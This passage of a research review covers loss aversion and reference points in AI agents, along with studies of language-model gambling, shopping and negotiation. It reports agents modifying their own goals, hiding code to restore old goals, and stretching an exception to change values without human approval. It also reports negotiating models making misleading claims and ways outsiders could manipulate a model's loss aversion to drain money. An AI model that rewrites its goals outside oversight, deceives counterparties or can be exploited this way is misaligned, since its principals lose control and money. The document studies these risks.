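Such an agent may also avoid news. Suppose it will receive 50 for each of two coin tosses that comes up heads, so it expects 50, and it counts every change in that expectation as a gain or loss. If it hears both results together, it has a one-in-four chance of a gain of 50 and a one-in-four chance of a loss of 50. With losses weighted twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2), this is worth 12.5 − 25 = −12.5. If it hears the results one at a time, each moves its expectation up or down by 25 and is worth −12.5 on average, for a total of −25.

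The agent would therefore rather not hear the first result early, even if knowing it would guarantee the agent an extra 10 units. Its principal would lose those units. An outsider who controls the news could charge the agent for withholding results, or threaten to send frequent reports. A tester should offer free, useful information at different times and see whether the agent ever declines it.

An agent can pass the test of keeping its preferences even if those preferences are poor. The agent with λ = 4 turns down a free lottery ticket because its choice resets its expectations. It assigns a value of −25 to having a successor that would accept the ticket, and would rather have one that also refuses.

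Tests of an impact penalty should also cover delegated work, because of the weakness that Naiff and Goel describe in measures based on the agent's own abilities.

### Changing a goal because others can see it

Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. This excludes cases where other people notice the change and treat the agent differently. Miller and colleagues study those cases. They argue that an agent will usually change its utility function only if it cares how others treat it, others can at least partly observe the function, and the change leaves it better off by its old function.

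An agent can benefit from changing its goal in ways that it couldn't by changing only its behaviour. Miller and colleagues give the example of a villain who will destroy everything the agent values unless it changes its utility function. The villain can scan that function, so behaving differently wouldn't satisfy him.

A promise is a less extreme case. Suppose Alice will do the agent a favour that raises its utility by 50 if she expects a reward that would lower its utility by 10. Once she has done the favour, the agent would rather not give the reward, and if she foresees this, she won't do the favour. If the agent visibly acquires a dislike of breaking promises that outweighs the 10, Alice can expect the reward, and the agent ends up 40 better off by its old utility function. A reputation for honesty can also persuade her, but Miller and colleagues note that it counts for less when an agent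 can repair its reputation by modifying itself.

In Miller and colleagues' bargaining example, two agents must split $100, and both get nothing if they disagree. If one has a reference point of $80 and would suffer enormously from getting less, Miller and colleagues expect the other to concede $80. But this works only if the penalty is for agreeing to less. If it applied equally to every result below $80, including disagreement, the agent would still prefer $70 to nothing, and the other side could offer $70.

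With the penalty on agreement, an agent gains from the change as long as not too many others have made it. Suppose ordinary agents split $100 equally with each other and concede $80 to an agent that insists on it, while two insistent agents get nothing. If a share q of agents insist, an insistent agent averages 80(1 − q) dollars and an ordinary one averages 50(1 − q) + 20q. Insisting earns more until q reaches 60%, when every agent averages $32, compared with $50 if none had changed.

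An agent can also lose by being visibly honest. In another of their examples, an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid just the fields if it can't tell which it faces. An agent known never to lie will say so when its castle is strong, so its silence reveals that the castle is weak. If the defender loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, the honest agent loses 50 on average and an agent known to lie loses 20.

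A change that helps now may lead to later changes that the original goal would rule out. Suppose the paperclip maker allies with a thumbtack maker, and both agree to value the two products equally. A third party that hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. War would leave 30 paperclips and 30 thumbtacks, while agreement would leave no paperclips and 140 thumbtacks. By the shared goal, agreement is worth 70 and war 30, so the former paperclip maker gives in and ends up with no paperclips.

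Miller and colleagues suggest that when the agent first changes its goal, it protect itself by adding a clause that allows another change only if that change is also acceptable under its original goal. Its allies, however, worry that the agent has hidden some code that will later restore its old goal. They therefore trust the change less, which makes it less valuable to the agent.

### How an endowment effect can evolve

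Evolution can produce a similar change without anyone choosing it. The endowment effect is people's tendency to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who had received a mug valued it about twice as highly as students who had not. In *Learning to Like What You Have* (2003), Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler propose that such attachment spread because it helped people bargain.

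In their model, each person owns one unit of one of two goods and meets a random owner of the other good. They barter, and Nash's rule determines the result. Consumption of x and y gives a person fitness F, which determines how fast their type spreads. But the person who starts with x bargains to increase

$$U = F(x, y) + e\,x$$

where e measures attachment to the good they own. Attachment makes the fallback of keeping everything more attractive, so the other side has to offer more. It also distorts the trade, because the owner keeps more of x than is best for fitness.

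For example, let F be 100(√x + √y), and let attachment add 20 for each unit of one's own good. The table shows how much fitness each side gains from trading.

| Who is attached to their own good | Gain of the x-owner | Gain of the y-owner |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 41 | 41 |
| Only the x-owner | 46 | 36 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

Huck and colleagues prove that, for anyone with no attachment or a negative one, slightly more attachment always increases fitness. A population without the endowment effect is therefore unstable. But the population as a whole doesn't benefit. In the example, when both sides are attached, each trades away 0.37 of a unit instead of half, and both gain less than if neither were attached.

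An agent that cared only about fitness and could visibly change itself would have the same reason to become attached, and would then want to stay attached. If the other side is unattached, the agent's new utility function gives 158 for keeping the attachment and 151 for dropping it.

The explanation requires traders to recognise each other's preferences at least roughly, because a seller whose attachment nobody can detect gets the distorted trade without the better terms. It also requires that a person's existing goods serve as their fallback in bargaining. Huck and colleagues defend this by pointing out that hunters and gatherers could go on consuming what they had while they negotiated. The explanation doesn't imply that an artificial agent needs an endowment effect, since the benefit depends on these conditions and disappears when every trader has the effect.

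### Would an agent keep a surrogate goal?

A surrogate goal, which draws threats away from what the principal values, is a strategic change that the agent may later want to undo. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky considers making an AI treat a piece of paper with a certain string on it as the worst thing that could exist. Anyone threatening the AI would then threaten to produce the paper. If an error reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with these papers instead of whatever people would find worst.

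He concludes that this wouldn't work, because the AI could reason about the paper as its designers had reasoned about human values. It would see that the only reason anyone might write the string is that its utility function forbids it, so it would leave the prohibition out of its successor's utility function.

The earlier surrogate-goal figures show when this objection applies. A target facing a threat lost 58 on average without a surrogate goal, and 28 with one if only its original goals counted. But an agent that has adopted the surrogate cares about it fully, so by its new preferences it still loses 58. If it deletes the surrogate and the threatener goes back to threatening the original goal, it again loses 58, so it gains nothing by deleting. If the threatener could never have harmed the original goal, deleting the surrogate reduces the loss to zero, which gives the agent a strong reason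 to do so.

Baumann adds that the agent may want to change its surrogate goal again, replacing the platinum sphere with something else. By the agent's current preferences, a successor with a new surrogate would lose only 28, so the agent would pay up to 30 for the replacement. The successor would then have the same reason to pay for another. The principal gained when the agent adopted the first surrogate, but each later replacement costs money and brings the principal nothing. An outsider who certifies changes of goal could collect a fee for each one.

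Yudkowsky's own fix is to choose an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting the goal would no longer prevent the event, so the agent would want its successor to keep trying to avoid it. The goal needs a low enough weight that the agent spends little effort on it. Choosing an event that would happen anyway conflicts with Baumann's reason for choosing the sphere, which was its rarity. The fix also leaves the agent free to add another surrogate goal that draws threats away from the first.

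Baumann doesn't think the objection is insurmountable, and offers several replies:

- **Valuing the new goals themselves.** The agent could care about keeping its modified utility function. In the example, a penalty of more than 30 for any change would stop the replacements. But it would also stop a useful change worth 20, and Baumann admits that it isn't clear how to implement such a commitment.
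- **A dormant goal.** The agent could adopt the surrogate only when someone threatens it. Until then it judges by its original goals, by which the surrogate reduces the loss from 58 to 28, so it seems to have no reason to remove the trigger. It might still want to replace the surrogate once a threat has activated it.
- **A policy instead of a new goal.** An agent with updateless decision theory, which follows the best overall rule, can respond to threats against the sphere as if it cared about the sphere. Its utility function stays the same, so there is nothing to delete.

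DiGiovanni likewise notes that an agent can respond to surrogate threats in this way without broadly changing its preferences. The agent then has no reason to replace its goal, but it does have a reason to break the policy, because if it doesn't mind money being burned, it loses nothing by refusing when someone threatens to burn it. The policy therefore works only if the agent can commit to it, or if something outside the agent's control carries it out. For example, the three-step scaffolding that Oesterheld and colleagues tested carries out the policy outside the model's control, since the model responds only to a rewritten threat.

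Rules meant to keep an agent's goals stable can also prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. He proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. The AI would have to judge for itself whether humans are unreachable and whether a change is a surrogate goal, so developers should test whether it invokes the exception when people are still available or for other kinds of changes.

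## Measuring reference dependence in language models

The tests so far start from a known utility function. Nobody writes down the utility function of a language model, so a tester has to infer the model's reference point, if it has one, from its choices.

### Estimating λ from coin flips

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered models 50–50 gambles with every combination of a gain G and a loss L from $5 to $14. The model could accept each gamble or refuse it and get nothing. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options, and fitted a curve to P, the probability that the model accepts:

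$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b_G\,G - b_L\,L$$

The left side, called the log-odds, is zero when the model accepts half the time. Setting it to zero gives the acceptance boundary:

$$G = \frac{b_L}{b_G}\,L - \frac{b_0}{b_G}$$

The slope b_L/b_G is the estimate of λ. If b₀ is zero, the boundary is simply G = λL.

For example, take these invented acceptance rates:

| | Loss of 5 | Loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
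| Gain of 10 | 73% | 12% |
| Gain of 14 | 93% | 40% |

The log-odds are 1.0 and −2.0 in the top row, and 2.6 and −0.4 in the bottom row. Raising the gain by 4 adds 1.6, or 0.4 per unit. Raising the loss by 5 subtracts 3, or 0.6 per unit. λ is therefore 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and b₀ is zero, so this model will risk losing 10 only for a gain of at least 15.

The constant matters when it isn't zero. Suppose a model accepts a bet only if the gain is at least 3 larger than the loss. The slope of its boundary is 1, but the smallest gain it accepts is 8 for a loss of 5, a ratio of 1.6, and 17 for a loss of 14, a ratio of about 1.2. A tester who offered only small bets and divided gain by loss would overestimate λ.

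A model's choices don't always give a usable estimate of λ. Several models that answered without first reasoning accepted more gambles as the loss grew, which suggests that they hadn't understood the task. Very consistent choices can also leave λ uncertain. If a model accepts every gamble with a positive average payoff and refuses whenever G = L, any λ slightly above 1 fits. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, therefore don't interpret λ when the fitted formula predicts at least 98% of a model's choices.

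### Locating the reference point

λ measures how sharply utility bends, but not where. To find the reference point, the tester can describe the same final outcomes from different starting points. The choice from the contract talks, between 105 for certain and a 70% chance of 120 with a 30% chance of 80, works well. As worked out earlier, an agent with λ = 2 makes the choices in the last column if it counts gains and losses from what it has just received.

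| Given first | Certain option | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +45 | 70% +60, 30% +20 | Gamble |
| 100 | +5 | 70% +20, 30% −20 | Certain option |
| 120 | −15 | 70% no change, 30% −40 | Gamble |

A tester who compared only the all-gains and all-losses versions would miss this agent's reference point, because the agent gambles in both. An agent with absolute utility makes the same choice in every row.

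The tester can then check whether the model's reference point is its holdings or its expectations by giving it 100 and announcing a forecast of 120. An agent with λ = 2 takes the certain option if it measures gains and losses from its holdings, and the gamble if it measures them from the forecast. The odds must stay visible to the model so that the forecast adds no information about the options.

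### Frames, endowments and purchase prices

Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, collected 2,550 decisions from GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4. Each scenario had a safe option and two riskier ones with the same average result. Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking when the scenario is about losses.

| Scenario | Chose a riskier option, gain version | Chose a riskier option, loss version |
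|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 11% | 92% |
| Border dispute | 33% | 75% |
| Maritime crisis | 45% | 76% |
| Business merger | 38% | 34% |
| Trade route | 18% | 12% |
| Career change | 57% | 12% |

The prediction holds for the game and the two military crises, fails for the merger and the trade route, and reverses for the career change. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the options in purely mathematical form, the effect disappeared. He concludes that the models learned it from the language people use to describe such situations.

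The championship result is weaker evidence than it looks. The game is tied in the gain version, while the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left in the loss version. A coach who cares only about winning has good reason to take more risk when far behind, whatever the reference point.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests endowments in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth. At baseline, the models bid too low by 2.67 on average. Giving them an endowment and describing payment as a deduction from it increased the shortfall to 3.40, and describing results as losses from a large starting sum increased it to 3.44. The results were noisy, but underbidding matters because it makes a bidder miss profitable purchases.

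Trading agents seem to judge gains and losses against the price they paid. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents were more willing to sell assets that had risen above that price, even after the researchers controlled for the agents' own forecasts. The asset's underlying value was constant and public, so the purchase price gave them no reason to sell. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) adds past highs and lows as reference points. When a share was still above its purchase price but had fallen from its peak, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B sold a little less and bought more.

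### λ is near 1 until the context changes

Tak and colleagues measured a λ of about 1 when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. They then steered the models towards fear in two ways. Prompting a model to feel afraid often made it refuse nearly every gamble, which left no boundary to fit. Adding a "fear" pattern to the model's internal activations had a milder effect. The smaller Qwen3 model then accepted a possible loss, however small, only if the gamble offered an extra gain.

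Marks and Vollberg estimated λ for nine models from choices involving £0.20 to £12. Seven of the estimates lie between 1.03 and 1.19. The other two are 0.88 for GPT-4o mini and 1.59 for Llama 4 Maverick, whose choices the formula fits poorly. All nine are well below the usual human estimates of about 2.

The same models also rated how each outcome would feel, from −50 to +50. Eight of the nine gave gains more extreme ratings than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains about +50 and large losses about −26. When two of the models rated many outcomes together, their ratings became almost proportional to the money. The ratings did not reliably explain choices better than the amounts of money did, so asking a model how a loss would feel can't replace the coin flips.

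In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) changed λ with a few sentences. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about a fictitious experiment in which most people had been either loss-averse or gain-seeking, then offered the models the same coin flips. The gain was always $6, and the loss ranged from $2 to $7. If a model accepted a loss of $4 but refused one of $5, they estimated λ as the average of 6/4 and 6/5, which is 1.35. In another experiment, the models first read the abstract of a research paper.

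| Model | What it read | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | People were loss-averse | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5 | People were gain-seeking | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | People were loss-averse | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | People were gain-seeking | 1.07 |
| GPT-4o | Abstract reporting strong loss aversion | 1.79 |
| GPT-4o | Abstract reporting almost none | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | Nothing | 1.09 |

The abstracts are weaker evidence than the fictitious experiment. With the abstracts, but not the experiment, the researchers told the models to answer using only the information provided, which encourages a model to copy what it reads.

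### Preference or imitation?

Yechiam and Tarabeih think the models were imitating people without drawing sensible conclusions from the text they were given. The fictitious experiment had about the same effect whether it involved 10,583 people or 43. In another test, the text said that people preferred 28 units of one currency to 26 units of another worth the same per unit. That choice shows only that people prefer more money, but the models then favoured the first currency.

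In a version where people really did prefer one currency, 37.5% of the model runs imitated that preference when doing so didn't reduce the average payoff, but only 17.0% did when it halved the payoff. When GPT-4o judged all the coin flips at once, the fictitious experiment affected its choices only where gain and loss were equal.

Other researchers have fitted utility functions to models' stated preferences, an approach set out in *Utility Engineering* (2025). In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), such functions correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, but the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are 30 for one item and 20 for another, the person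 should want 10 to swap the better item for the worse. The models' answers departed from this pattern enough that no single utility function could represent them faithfully.

A model's vulnerability to exploitation depends more on who can change its λ than on whether that λ is a real preference. Suppose an agent holds a coin flip that wins 6 or loses 4, worth 1 on average. An outsider shows it a report that people are loss-averse, and its λ becomes 1.74. It now values the coin flip at (6 − 1.74 × 4)/2 = −0.48, so it will pay up to 0.28 to get rid of it. The outsider takes the coin flip and the fee, then shows the agent a report that people are gain-seeking. Its λ becomes 0.94, so it values the coin flip at 1.12 and will pay up to 1.19 to get it back. If it pays the maximum both times, it ends up with the same coin flip and 1.47 less money.

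Nobody appears to have tried this trade on a model, and it works only if the later report replaces the earlier one. The same change in λ would also help a threatener. An agent that counts a concession as a forgone gain and values each unit equally would concede up to 47 to avoid a 50% chance of losing 100 if λ = 0.94, and up to 87 if λ = 1.74.

Tak and colleagues found a pattern that might let an outsider drain money from a model without changing the wording of the prompt. When asked to price ordinary objects such as a mug, all the models they tested gave lower selling prices than buying prices on average. People usually do the reverse. If a model would sell a mug for 8 and buy it for 10, an outsider could buy it and sell it back, gaining 2 each time. The researchers suggest that models trained to be helpful quote fair prices instead of trying to get the best deal. The models gave these prices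 in response to separate prompts, so a tester would need to check whether the prices hold across consecutive trades.

### What buying and negotiating agents lose

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the effect of framing in monetary terms. They showed shopping agents two equivalent products, one with the line "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". They then raised the price of the first until the agent chose it only half the time.

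| Model | Highest premium for "keep it" | On a $130 product |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | $29 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.3% | $12 |
| Claude Sonnet | 7.6% | $10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | $2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | $0 |

Both lines state the same fact, so the agent gets nothing for the premium it pays. How often an agent picks a product at equal prices is a poor measure of this loss. GPT-4o picked a product marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time, but would pay only 1.6% more for it. It picked the "keep it" product 72% of the time and would pay 22.3% more. The premiums also depend on how sensitive a model is to price in general, and rewording the task changed the premiums for strong cues by up to 8 percentage points.

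In negotiations, a high opening price works as an anchor. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, ran 322 simulated negotiations per condition over goods from online classified ads. In one condition, they told the seller to open above its target price. They measured the buyer's result on a scale where one point equals 70% of the gap between the two sides' target prices, so a fall of 0.37 means the price rose by about 26% of that gap.

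| Model on both sides | Buyer's utility, ordinary opening | Buyer's utility, high opening | Price increase, as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | 38% |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | 44% |

In one example, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. They settled at $2,150 when the opening offer was $2,550 and at $2,450 when it was $2,750, so the higher opening offer cost the buyer $300.

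When the researchers warned GPT-4o buyers about the tactic, the buyers still lost most of what they had lost without a warning. This suggests that a high opening offer does more than persuade buyers that the goods are worth more. Reasoning helped more than the warning alone. Once warned, QwQ, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5, lost nothing on average, while Qwen2.5 itself still lost 0.20 on the utility scale.

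GPT-4o buyers often reported being happier after paying more. In 32 of 50 negotiations that the researchers examined closely, the buyer reported higher satisfaction when the seller opened with a high price, perhaps because the buyer had talked the seller down from it. A principal who judged the agent by its reported satisfaction would miss the loss.

Opening positions also had too much influence in other studies. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents correctly worked out what the other side wanted, but their agreements depended more on the opening offers than on what each side valued. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers paid less on average when they made the first offer. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people settled near $230,000, the midpoint of the possible deals. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini drifted towards the seller's minimum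 of $225,000 whichever side they were on, which costs a seller about $5,000.

False claims about a fallback have done less damage. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain with copies of themselves over groceries. Sometimes one side knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. The informed side often made misleading claims about its limit, and the other side tended to believe them, but the informed side still did worse. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, buyers got 52% of the gains from trade when both sides knew both limits, and 70% when only the seller did. Informed agents made less aggressive opening offers than uninformed ones and conceded more.

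A false claim can also prevent a deal. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 implied that offers above 22.4 would not cover its cost, and a GPT-5.1 buyer repeated the claim in its reasoning. The seller then refused a price of 26, which would have given it 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, and both got nothing.

An agent's own instructions can cost it money too. In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) told buyers to show an emotion while negotiating the prices of 350 products. "Happy" buyers reached a deal in 28.9% of negotiations, at an average discount of 10.1%. "Fearful" buyers got 17.4% off but reached a deal only 3.5% of the time, and "angry" buyers almost never reached one. The buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half of the negotiations, so refusing was correct in those cases.

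Evidence on threats is thinner, since no money changed hands when Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals.

### Does a measured λ predict losses?

These studies either estimate λ or measure the damage, but don't compare the two in the same model. With nothing to read beforehand, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09, which suggests almost no loss aversion. But it would pay 22% more for a product because of how the seller worded the return rate, and a high opening price cost it a quarter of the bargaining gap. A λ near 1 on coin flips therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will resist framing when it shops, and a high λ wouldn't prove that it will lose money, since even people's λ for money is a weak predictor of their λ for effort.

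*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) uses a task closer to real work, in which a simulated metals trader received a memo from management about earlier gains or losses. Before anyone else contacted them, agents that read the loss version traded more on every trading day of every experiment. But the two versions differed in the results they reported as well as in their wording, and the researchers draw no conclusion about the effect on profit.

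The tests also omit many of the conditions under which agents are used. Most offer one hypothetical choice at a time, while the drains described earlier need a series of trades. Many of the results come from GPT-4o and other models from 2024, and the reasoning models did better in several tests. A company's agent also has its own instructions, memory and spending limits, any of which could change λ. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that users with weaker agents lost significant sums to stronger ones, so some losses in negotiation result from differences in general ability rather than from a reference point.

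A tester could check directly whether models with a higher λ overpay by more. The tester would first estimate λ for several models under the instructions they will have when deployed, with and without text from the other side. Each model would then use a small real budget to buy the same goods from a scripted seller, who varies the opening price, the framing and the claimed fallback. If the models with a higher λ don't overpay by more, the tester should judge models by how much they overpay and ignore λ.
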